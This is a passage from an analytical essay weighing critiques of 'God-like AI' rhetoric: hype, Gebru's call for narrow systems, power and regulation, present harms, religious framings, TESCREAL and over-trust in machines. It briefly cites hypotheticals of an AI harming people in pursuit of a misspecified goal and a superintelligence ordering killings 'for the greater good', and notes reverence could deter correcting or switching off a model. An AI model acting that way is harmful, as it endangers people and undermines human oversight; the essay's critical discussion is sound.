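Some versions of the forecast are also very hard to test. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) uses "deep hype" for promises of civilisational change set so far in an undefined future that nobody can verify them now, which sustains attention and investment for longer than ordinary hype would. He argues that vagueness helps promoters because they can revise the promise after a disappointment, whereas a drug like insulin either works or doesn't. Hogarth's definition is easier to test, since most of it can be compared with test results. The exception is "infinite self-improvement", because no finite run of improvements could confirm it and a promoter could explain away any pause.

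### Building something nobody has defined

Another of Gebru's objections would hold even if AGI were possible. In a talk in February 2023, she asked, "Why attempt to build some undefined system that kind of sounds like a god?" The Stanford Daily's *‘Utopia for Whom?’* (2023) reports that she called trying to build AGI "an inherently unsafe practice" and wanted "well-scoped, well-defined systems" instead. Hogarth quotes her as saying, "Don't attempt to build a God."

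Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that nobody can test a system meant to perform any task the way engineers test a car's brakes. Engineers fix the speed, the load and the road surface, and decide beforehand what stopping distance counts as a pass. As Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* explains, their reason is that nobody can list the conditions such a system has to work in.

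The builders don't agree on what they are aiming for. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Its agreement with Microsoft, according to the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, treats AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits, a target that is no use to a safety engineer.

In 2005 Hogarth himself built the kind of system Gebru prefers, a program that labelled breast-cancer biopsy images. It had one kind of input and a known set of right answers, so anyone could count its mistakes before a hospital used it.

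He thought Gebru's advice "chimes with what many alignment researchers have been arguing". He didn't explain why, but his account of alignment suggests a reason. Developers can't predict what a large general model will do, and Russell's ocean AI kills everyone because the people instructing it couldn't write down everything they cared about. Both problems shrink when the task is narrow. But Gebru and the alignment researchers had different reasons for agreeing on what to build. The researchers were afraid that a general system would work, while Gebru told her audience that the companies "can't do that", and then asked whether anybody would want it if they could.

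One reply to Gebru's argument is that general-purpose models now exist, and people like them precisely because nobody had to specify every use in advance. Employers also hire people without being able to list everything they might do. But unlike a model, an employee works at human speed, in one place at a time, and can be imprisoned for a crime. Kinniment and her colleagues also report that AI models' abilities are getting harder to measure, which is roughly what we would expect if Gebru is right.

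But giving a system a narrow task isn't enough to make it safe. Facial recognition is a well-scoped task, yet Bender and Alex Hanna put wrongful arrests first in their list of existing AI dangers for Scientific American in 2023. A clear specification makes proper testing possible, but someone still has to test the system and act on the results.

### Who gains from the talk

James O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025) that talk of superintelligence is a strategy for gaining power. He says that AI companies' leaders present themselves as "humanity's reluctant guardians", a role that requires "massive capital investment, minimal regulation and concentrated decision-making authority". In his account, their warnings of catastrophe make them seem indispensable, the race to build AGI justifies whatever they spend,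 and their claim to a unique responsibility helps them deflect democratic oversight.

O'Sullivan's main case is OpenAI in November 2023, when the board tried to dismiss Sam Altman over concerns about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned while most of the directors who had opposed him left the board. This is good evidence that financial interests prevailed, but poor evidence that talking about superintelligence gives people power, because the directors could appeal to the same mission of protecting humanity and most of them still lost their seats. O'Sullivan accepts that the rhetoric gives way when it conflicts with the interests of capital.

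Hogarth is a useful test of O'Sullivan's account because he openly compared AI to a god. The account mostly fails on capital. Hogarth wanted governments to restrict the newest chips, and he later sold his Anthropic shares at a price that cost him a fortune. He intended to keep investing in alignment start-ups, which stood to gain if people took his warning seriously, but that interest was small compared with the one he gave up. The account fails completely on light regulation, since he wanted to make it illegal to build God-like AI outside one secure facility.

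The complaint about concentrated authority is harder to answer. Hogarth's Island would give a few experts control of the world's most powerful technology. Intergovernmental control would answer the complaint about profit, but he doesn't explain how ordinary people would have any say. A little over two months after the essay, the government put him in charge of its taskforce, so he gained authority from the warning, if not money.

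O'Sullivan's own examples also fit poorly with "minimal regulation". He objects that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI placed its most forceful obligations on developers of the largest models, the would-be guardians, who had to share technical information with the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which did give the companies lighter rules, but his stated reason was American leadership in AI, not that superintelligence was too dangerous for governments to handle.

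AI Now better explains how the talk can help companies even when nobody poses as a guardian. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", a goal so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over everything else. Its example is Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who dismissed AI's harm to the climate because, he said, humans aren't set up to coordinate on climate change. If AGI has the best chance of solving the problem, building more data centres counts as climate policy. AI Now points out that promoters of earlier technical fixes at least had to show how the fix would work, while promoters of AGI can appeal to a sufficiently powerful future machine without explaining how it would solve the problem.

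AI Now adds that existential-risk arguments often have the same effect, because they portray flawed systems as all-powerful and encourage an arms race with China. This is partly right, since Hogarth's fear of unlimited harm can outweigh every other consideration just as easily as Schmidt's hope of unlimited benefit can. But the two men want opposite things, and the effect of Hogarth's argument depends on who believes it. An investor might buy shares in Anthropic, while a legislator would try to shut the race down.

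AI Now also cites a survey, published in March 2025, of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76 per cent of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. This result was a reasonable objection to the sales pitch, but it concerned one method and came before most of the progress METR has measured.

Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* that protesters, too, unintentionally reinforce corporate hype and power when they treat "AI" as a single agent, because the term doesn't refer to one coherent thing.

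Critics of the framing have interests too. Yann LeCun, who mocked the 2023 letter, was then Meta's chief AI scientist, and open models suited Meta's business. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that the letter promoted a narrative that benefited supporters of the Future of Life Institute, which had organised it. The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute. But Mitchell worked for Hugging Face, a company that depends on developers sharing models freely. Academics who study present harms also compete with alignment researchers for grants and for ministers' attention.

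None of this shows who is right. People who stand to gain from a claim may still be correct, so the sensible response is to check the claim itself. Their interests matter most when nobody can check. Anthropic stood to gain from solving a famous problem soon after its stock-market flotation, but the proof checkers would have rejected a bad proof regardless. By contrast, outsiders can't check Anthropic's explanation that its redactions to METR's assessment protected information that could help other developers. The explanation may well be true, but it is fair to trust it less because of the company's interest.

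### Attention to present harms

In 2023 the journal Nature urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. The worry is that people who hear about extinction will care less about biased software or lost jobs. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The samples were 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

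In Hoes and Gilardi's experiment, participants read five headlines with short lead texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in tone. They describe the headlines by theme and don't report testing god language. Their results therefore concern warnings of catastrophe, and calling an AI a god might affect people differently.

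They then asked how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. As intended, the existential headlines raised AI's perceived capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Perceived capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, whereas it should have fallen if the headlines were a distraction. The increase in the third study was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses.

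In the second study, however, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The drop was probably noise, since the larger third study found a change of +0.11, indistinguishable from zero. It still shouldn't be ignored, because it is the biggest effect on immediate harms in either direction. Five headlines are also little exposure compared with years of news coverage. In *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems, which is a more cautious claim than the paper's title.

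The experiments can't settle O'Sullivan's version of the charge, which is about governments. Survey respondents can worry about a second thing without worrying less about the first, but governments have limited time and money. A parliamentary committee that spends a morning on superintelligence can't spend the same morning on warehouse surveillance, and a regulator can't hire two people with one salary. All the hearings and money could therefore shift to superintelligence even if public concern didn't change.

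O'Sullivan says that they have moved, and gives Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce as an example of a body devoted to extreme, hypothetical risks. Yet Hogarth told the taskforce to start with cyberattacks and pathogens, and its successor also works on fraud, which already happens. To show that extreme risks distracted ministers, O'Sullivan would need evidence that they would otherwise have spent the money on something like protecting workers from algorithmic management, rather than on something unrelated, such as roads. He doesn't compare hearings, staff and budgets before and after 2023, which would be a start.

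Hogarth thought governments should tackle present and future harms together, and that this must be possible when companies were spending billions of dollars on AI. But that money belongs to the companies, and a public body such as a labour inspectorate can't spend it unless a legislature taxes it first.

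## Is the belief in God-like AI religious, and would that matter?

People who call the belief in God-like AI a religion are sometimes describing it and sometimes condemning it. Sammons (2026) does both in *Meet TESCREAL, Silicon Valley's New Faith*, an article in a Catholic magazine. He writes that the creed of many Silicon Valley leaders "amounts to a new religion" and is "an ape of Catholicism". An atheist could agree that the creed is a religion, but calling it an imitation of Catholicism is a criticism only if Catholicism is true.

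Critics similarly conflate several other objections: that talk of AGI resembles prophecy, that "god" is a misleading metaphor, that treating a machine as divine is idolatry, and that people will trust a machine's judgement over their own. The last two objections could both be right even if God-like AI is impossible.

### Prophecy and prediction

Robert Geraci, who studies religion and technology at Knox College, noticed apocalyptic language about AI in the early 2000s and published a book on it, *Apocalyptic AI*, in 2010. In ancient Jewish and Christian writing, an apocalypse was a revelation that encouraged people in hard times with God's promise of a new world, where believers would live in glorious new bodies. Geraci told AP (2025) that writers on AI "slide out God" and replace him with some cosmic law of science. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor whose work helped inspire the book, expects people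 to merge with machines and become a million times more intelligent by 2045. He eventually said yes when AP's reporter asked whether AI was his religion.

Geraci offers two explanations for the spread of this language. Executives now have a financial incentive to say that AGI is close, which hardly existed twenty years ago, and people who have given up ordinary religion may look for transcendence elsewhere. These explain why somebody might believe in AGI without good evidence, but they don't show that the evidence is bad. The physicist Max Tegmark, who helped organise the 2023 pause letter, told AP that some companies were engaged in a "pseudoreligious pursuit to try to build an alternative God", but he still takes the danger seriously enough to campaign against it.

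Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, makes the comparison at greater length. Eschatology is the part of theology that deals with the end of the world. In his account, technologists prophesy a godlike machine in 2027, the faithful upload their minds to it and live forever, and everyone else suffers a robot apocalypse. This caricature combines several people's views, and uploading plays no part in Hogarth's argument.

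Lindsay, a security scholar at Georgia Tech, also argues that stories about AGI contradict themselves, and that contradictory premises can prove anything. If a statement P is both true and false, then "P or Q" is true for any Q because P is true, and Q must be true because P is false. Logicians call this the principle of explosion. Lindsay's example is a book by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and others, who write that AI will be "a key determinant of order in the world" and also that it is a "destabilizing force". But both claims can be true, as they were of nuclear weapons, which shaped the post-war order and also came close to destroying it.

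His better argument is that computers don't care about anything, so they can't supply the judgement about goals and values that military decisions need. He puts the chance of AGI appearing in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at "approximately zero". The poor results of 2026 models on tasks that need judgement give him some support, but they come nowhere near justifying a figure that low. A machine that cares about nothing could still be very dangerous, as Russell's ocean-cleaning AI illustrates.

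Describing something in religious language doesn't make it imaginary. The atomic bomb worked, yet Fortune (2023) recounts that J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built it, named its first test "Trinity" after a John Donne sonnet and later said that physicists had "known sin". It is more useful to ask whether a belief leads to predictions that could fail, and what believers do when those predictions fail.

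Attaching a date to a prediction isn't enough to keep the belief behind it checkable. Shullenberger (2026), in *Silicon Valley has embraced a strange new faith*, an opinion essay for The Washington Post, unintentionally supplies a good example. He compares Silicon Valley to a "burned-over district", after the part of New York State that religious revivals swept through in the early 19th century. The preacher William Miller had many followers there, and he predicted that Christ would return by 1844. When the date passed, some of his followers decided that the event had taken place in heaven, where nobody could check.

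Forecasts of AGI have at least moved with events. Uyar (2024) reports in *ASI as the New God* that in 2022 the Metaculus forecasting community expected human-level AI in the 2040s, and that its estimate moved to about 2030 after the launch of GPT-4. But forecasters can easily bring a date forward after good news, so a harder test is whether they would push it back if progress stalled.

Elon Musk has predicted that "Money won't matter in 2036." Kahn (2026), in *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, thinks this is a sales pitch and a religious vision, not an economic forecast. Kahn may be right about Musk's purpose, but the prediction will still have been wrong if people are worrying about rent in 2036.

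Some beliefs in the same circles do fail the test. The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* describes Roko's Basilisk, the idea that a future AI would torture forever anyone who had heard of it and not done everything possible to help create it. A user posted the idea on LessWrong, an online forum for self-described rationalists, and the forum's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, eventually banned discussion of it. No observation today could count against the idea, and the threat draws people in much as the fear of hell does. But Hogarth's argument doesn't rely on the Basilisk, and people can worry about AI development without believing in it.

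### The TESCREAL argument

Gebru and Torres argued in 2024 that the pursuit of AGI comes from a bundle of ideologies they call "TESCREAL". The letters stand for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to enhance people with technology, and Extropians are an especially optimistic branch of transhumanists. Singularitarians expect runaway machine intelligence, and cosmists want intelligent life to spread through space. Rationalists try to reason better, effective altruists try to do the most good with their money and careers, and longtermists give great weight to people in the far future.

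In DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres argue that the moral framework behind much of the effort to build AGI comes from Anglo-American eugenics, the movement to "improve" humanity through selective breeding. They say that the eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes survive among people building AGI, and that these people use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability.

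Even if the history is right, it doesn't show that AGI is impossible. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also pioneered statistical correlation, and the method is valid regardless of his politics. The origins of a belief matter more when the question is what somebody will do with power. Even a perfectly obedient superintelligence would have to obey somebody, and The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the Intelligence Age* (2026) argues that aligning AI with the values of Silicon Valley engineers is no safeguard if those values are the problem.

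Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label "TESCREAL" is informative, and it doesn't predict what people will do about AI. Yudkowsky, a leading Rationalist, now wants an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on new large training runs, while others given the same label run companies that carry out such runs. If the same ideologies lead some people to build AGI and others to try to ban it, something else must explain the difference, perhaps money or temperament.

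Shullenberger argues more narrowly, about motives, that the technology industry used to be concerned with means and turned to ultimate ends with AI. As a teenager, Yudkowsky called the pursuit of superintelligence "the Interim Meaning of Life". The motive would matter in practice, because a narrower system that cures cancer should satisfy someone who wants AI for that purpose, but would not satisfy someone who wants superintelligence for its own sake.

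But one teenager's essay is weak evidence about the people who run AI companies today. Shullenberger says that the founders of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI share a "millenarian pursuit of quasi-divine superintelligence", meaning they expect it to bring in a new age. Amodei has twice published objections to quasi-religious thinking about AI. He could be mistaken about himself, but showing that would require evidence from his decisions. Yudkowsky also changed his mind about whether anyone should build the thing he had once called the meaning of life, though not about its importance.

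### The collider and the bomb

Hodan Omaar criticised Hogarth's phrase in *Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios* (Omaar, 2023), a statement to a US Senate forum on 6 December 2023. Omaar, then a policy analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, quoted his definition and compared the phrase with the old accusation that genetic engineers and pioneers of artificial insemination were "playing God". She said that people who talk this way use religion to frame an issue in a deliberately polarising way. In her view, they play down the benefits and imply that scientists, who unlike God are fallible, will cause a disaster.

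"Playing God" is a complaint about scientists, however, while Hogarth's "God-like" describes a machine, so someone could think God-like AI possible and see nothing impious in building it. Omaar's point that the word easily misleads is stronger. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, describes the AGI that the industry promises investors as "sentient, omniscient and omnipotent". Hogarth's definition doesn't require any of these, so refuting all three would not affect his argument.

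Omaar's main comparison is with the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. Journalists called it the "God machine" because physicists were using it to look for the Higgs boson, which a popular book from 1993 had called the "God particle". Some people feared the collider would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. It didn't, and Omaar says halting the research would have been misguided.

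Physicists had good reasons to dismiss that fear before they switched the machine on. Omaar cites a 2001 paper that said colliders might become "black hole factories", but the black holes it described were tiny and would evaporate almost at once. Cosmic rays have also been hitting the Earth at higher energies for billions of years without creating a black hole that swallowed it. There is no comparable reassurance about superintelligent AI, because it has no natural equivalent with such a long record.

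Hogarth's contrast between AI developers and the physicists before the Trinity test of July 1945 simplifies the history. He said the physicists could at least calculate that the atmosphere would not catch fire. Physics Today describes estimates by the physicist Hans Bethe indicating that the bomb would not be hot enough to ignite the air. But nobody had measured how readily the relevant nuclei fuse, so physicists couldn't rule ignition out. Edward Teller and two colleagues wrote a fuller report only the following year.

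Jason Matheny, then director of CSET, a security research centre at Georgetown University, said that the calculations showing that the atmosphere could not ignite came only after the Trinity test, and that by one account Enrico Fermi had put the chance as high as 10 per cent. In *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Horgan records Bethe calling the idea "absolute nonsense". Bethe was right that the atmosphere would not ignite, but in the interview he sounds more certain than the measurements of 1945 could justify.

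Hogarth therefore gave the physicists too much credit, but his contrast still holds. The physicists knew they had to work out whether fusing nuclei would heat the air faster than it lost heat. Nobody knows what to measure to establish that a much more capable AI model will do as people intend. The comparison may even support Hogarth's argument more than he realised, since the physicists had a good theory and still went ahead before they had all the data.

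The lack of a theory means that Hogarth can't calculate the risk from AI and Omaar can't rule it out, but it doesn't show that AI is dangerous. Omaar accepts that the risk remains possible, telling the senators that since experts disagree, policymakers will have to "contend with the potential risks of AGI". She proposed an institute, modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, that companies could join voluntarily. It would agree on a definition of AGI, develop tests for it and prepare a response. Hogarth would probably have thought this too late, because he feared what might happen before anyone had finished testing.

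Omaar concluded that apocalyptic religious language "only serves to prevent good-faith efforts" to deal with the risks, but Hogarth's work at the UK taskforce is a counterexample.

### The work of human hands

Idolatry means giving the devotion that belongs to God to something else. The blogger religionprof (2026), in *Religion And Rogue AI*, worries less about a machine uprising than about people treating "the work of their hands as divine". The Christian Post's *Former Google exec warns AI could become idol* (2026) reports a similar warning from Vic Gundotra, who embraced Catholicism after reflecting on the complexity of the universe.

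*AI Has a God Problem* (Higgins, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report from October, describes a sermon by Joseph Hutchinson, the pastor of a Baptist church in Orangeburg, South Carolina. Hutchinson started from the Book of Revelation and told his congregation of about 150 that "AI wants to be God". He told Higgins that in roughly 50 years of preaching he had not heard as much anxiety about anything else, including wars and the economy. Hutchinson's warning is harder to support than religionprof's because it is about what the machine wants, and people can make an idol of something that wants nothing, as the Israelites did with the golden calf.

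Other religious critics are more concerned about the builders. Pope Leo's encyclical of May 2026, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Pope's encyclical injects religion into AI debate* (2026), uses the biblical story of the Tower of Babel to criticise any project that "sacrifices human dignity for efficiency" and tries to reach heaven without God's blessing. Father Paolo Benanti, who advised him on it, wrote that a "new priesthood" had emerged in Silicon Valley. The Indian theologian Vinay Samuel warned that AI had revived an ancient urge "to play God", according to Christian Daily International's *AI cannot become conscious, Indian theologian Vinay Samuel argues*. These criticisms are about pride, and would apply even if nobody worshipped a machine.

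At least one person, the engineer Anthony Levandowski, has proposed worshipping AI. Christian Today's *Why Artificial Intelligence can never be the way* describes Way of the Future, a religious organisation he founded to promote "a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence" and its worship. But Hogarth, Leahy and his colleagues are not worshipping AI, since they compare it to a god to frighten people and want to ban it. Believers can also accept their forecast without contradicting their faith, because a machine could be far more powerful than every human being and still not be God.

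People can make the charge of idolatry without rejecting AI. Walter Kim, the president of the National Association of Evangelicals, sees great opportunities in the technology, and he signed a multifaith statement on AI ethics at the Vatican in October 2025. In *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI* (Kim, 2026), he writes, "We must shape AI before it shapes us." A secular reader has no reason to accept the theology, but can still agree with the Pope that efficiency isn't worth the loss of human dignity.

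### Obeying a machine

Tevfik Uyar mainly argues that people may come to regard a superintelligence as infallible, whether or not they worship it. People already trust a one-dollar calculator to multiply two five-digit numbers and don't check the answer. Uyar thinks a system that had ended a famine or prevented a war would earn similar trust about almost everything. Each success would strengthen the belief that it was always right, so people would give it more authority. Politicians would find it comfortable to leave hard decisions to it. Since few people could follow its reasoning, technical experts would stand between the machine and the public, much as priests do. Uyar calls this a "technocratic theocracy".

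He imagines a superintelligence with an excellent record announcing "100 names to kill tomorrow for the greater good of future generations". Obeying it would be a mistake, though people might assume it knew something they didn't. Anyone can check a calculator with pencil and paper, but nobody could check that the hundred deaths were necessary, because the disaster they supposedly prevented would never happen. Curing diseases is also evidence of medical skill, which doesn't give anyone the right to decide who should die.

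Uyar reports no experiments on whether people would make that mistake, and relies on myths and analogies, such as Prometheus and the Egyptian gods of the Nile flood. He says that people will "undoubtedly" be devoted to a "feeding god" and stop questioning its decisions. But Job was devoted to God and still questioned him at length, and voters regularly throw out governments under which they had plenty to eat.

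Uyar recommends teaching critical thinking, making AI development transparent and preventing a monopoly, but doubts these measures would be enough. He suggests that laws could keep AI out of political decisions unless it is "completely transparent and explainable". If Hogarth is right about how little developers understand their models, such a law would bar every large model from political decisions.

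People can trust AI too much even if it isn't superintelligent. RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) discusses a "chatbot Jesus" that takes confessions, and warns that chatbots aren't equipped to avoid reinforcing harmful thoughts. Christianity Today's *AI Is Weakening Pastors' Authority* (2026) objects to Christians taking pastoral guidance from technology that "won't give an account for their souls". The same objection applies outside church, because a chatbot can't lose its licence for terrible advice as a doctor can. Such trust does the most harm when the machine is worse than it seems, so even people who doubt that AI will become God-like have reason to worry about excessive trust in it.

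On 3 October 2026 Sam Altman wrote that attempts to "ascribe religious force or a surrender of human judgment" to AI made him "very uncomfortable", and he called them "a real safety issue". He didn't explain why in the post. One possible reason is that people who revere a model will follow its bad advice. Another is that they will be reluctant to correct it or switch it off.

He didn't say whom he meant either. Berkowitz (2026), in *OpenAI's Altman*, read the post as an indirect criticism of Anthropic. IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Warns Against 'Religious Force' in AI* (2026) connected it with Musk's xAI chatbot Grok, which had called Jesus the Son of God at a user's request. Berkowitz's reading is more plausible, because a report on Anthropic's private meetings with religious scholars had appeared four days earlier.

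The New York Times' *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026) describes months of meetings with dozens of scholars, many of whom had to sign nondisclosure agreements. Christopher Olah, an Anthropic co-founder, wanted to learn how centuries of moral thought might help make the company's Claude models behave well, and to raise the possibility that the models were conscious. Mois Navon, an Orthodox rabbi and former computer engineer, concluded over dinner that Olah and his colleagues were "relating to it like a conscious being". According to Berkowitz, Olah considered having models make Catholic-style confessions, partly to shape their later behaviour.

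Asking scholars how a model should behave is nearly the opposite of asking people to obey it. Anthropic isn't the only company seeking such advice. PBS News' *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* (2026) reports that executives are consulting leaders of various faiths because they accept that laboratories can't answer moral questions alone. This still carries some risk, because users who hear that rabbis and priests helped to train a chatbot may give its moral advice more weight than it deserves.

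Altman has a commercial interest in criticising a rival, and AP notes that he has himself called OpenAI's technology a "magic intelligence in the sky". His warning about surrendering judgement is still sound, but it doesn't settle whether Claude is conscious. A conscious being can deserve consideration without deserving obedience. A small child, for example, matters as much as any adult but isn't put in charge of the household finances. People can also obey something that nobody considers conscious, as some drivers have done when following satnav directions into lakes.
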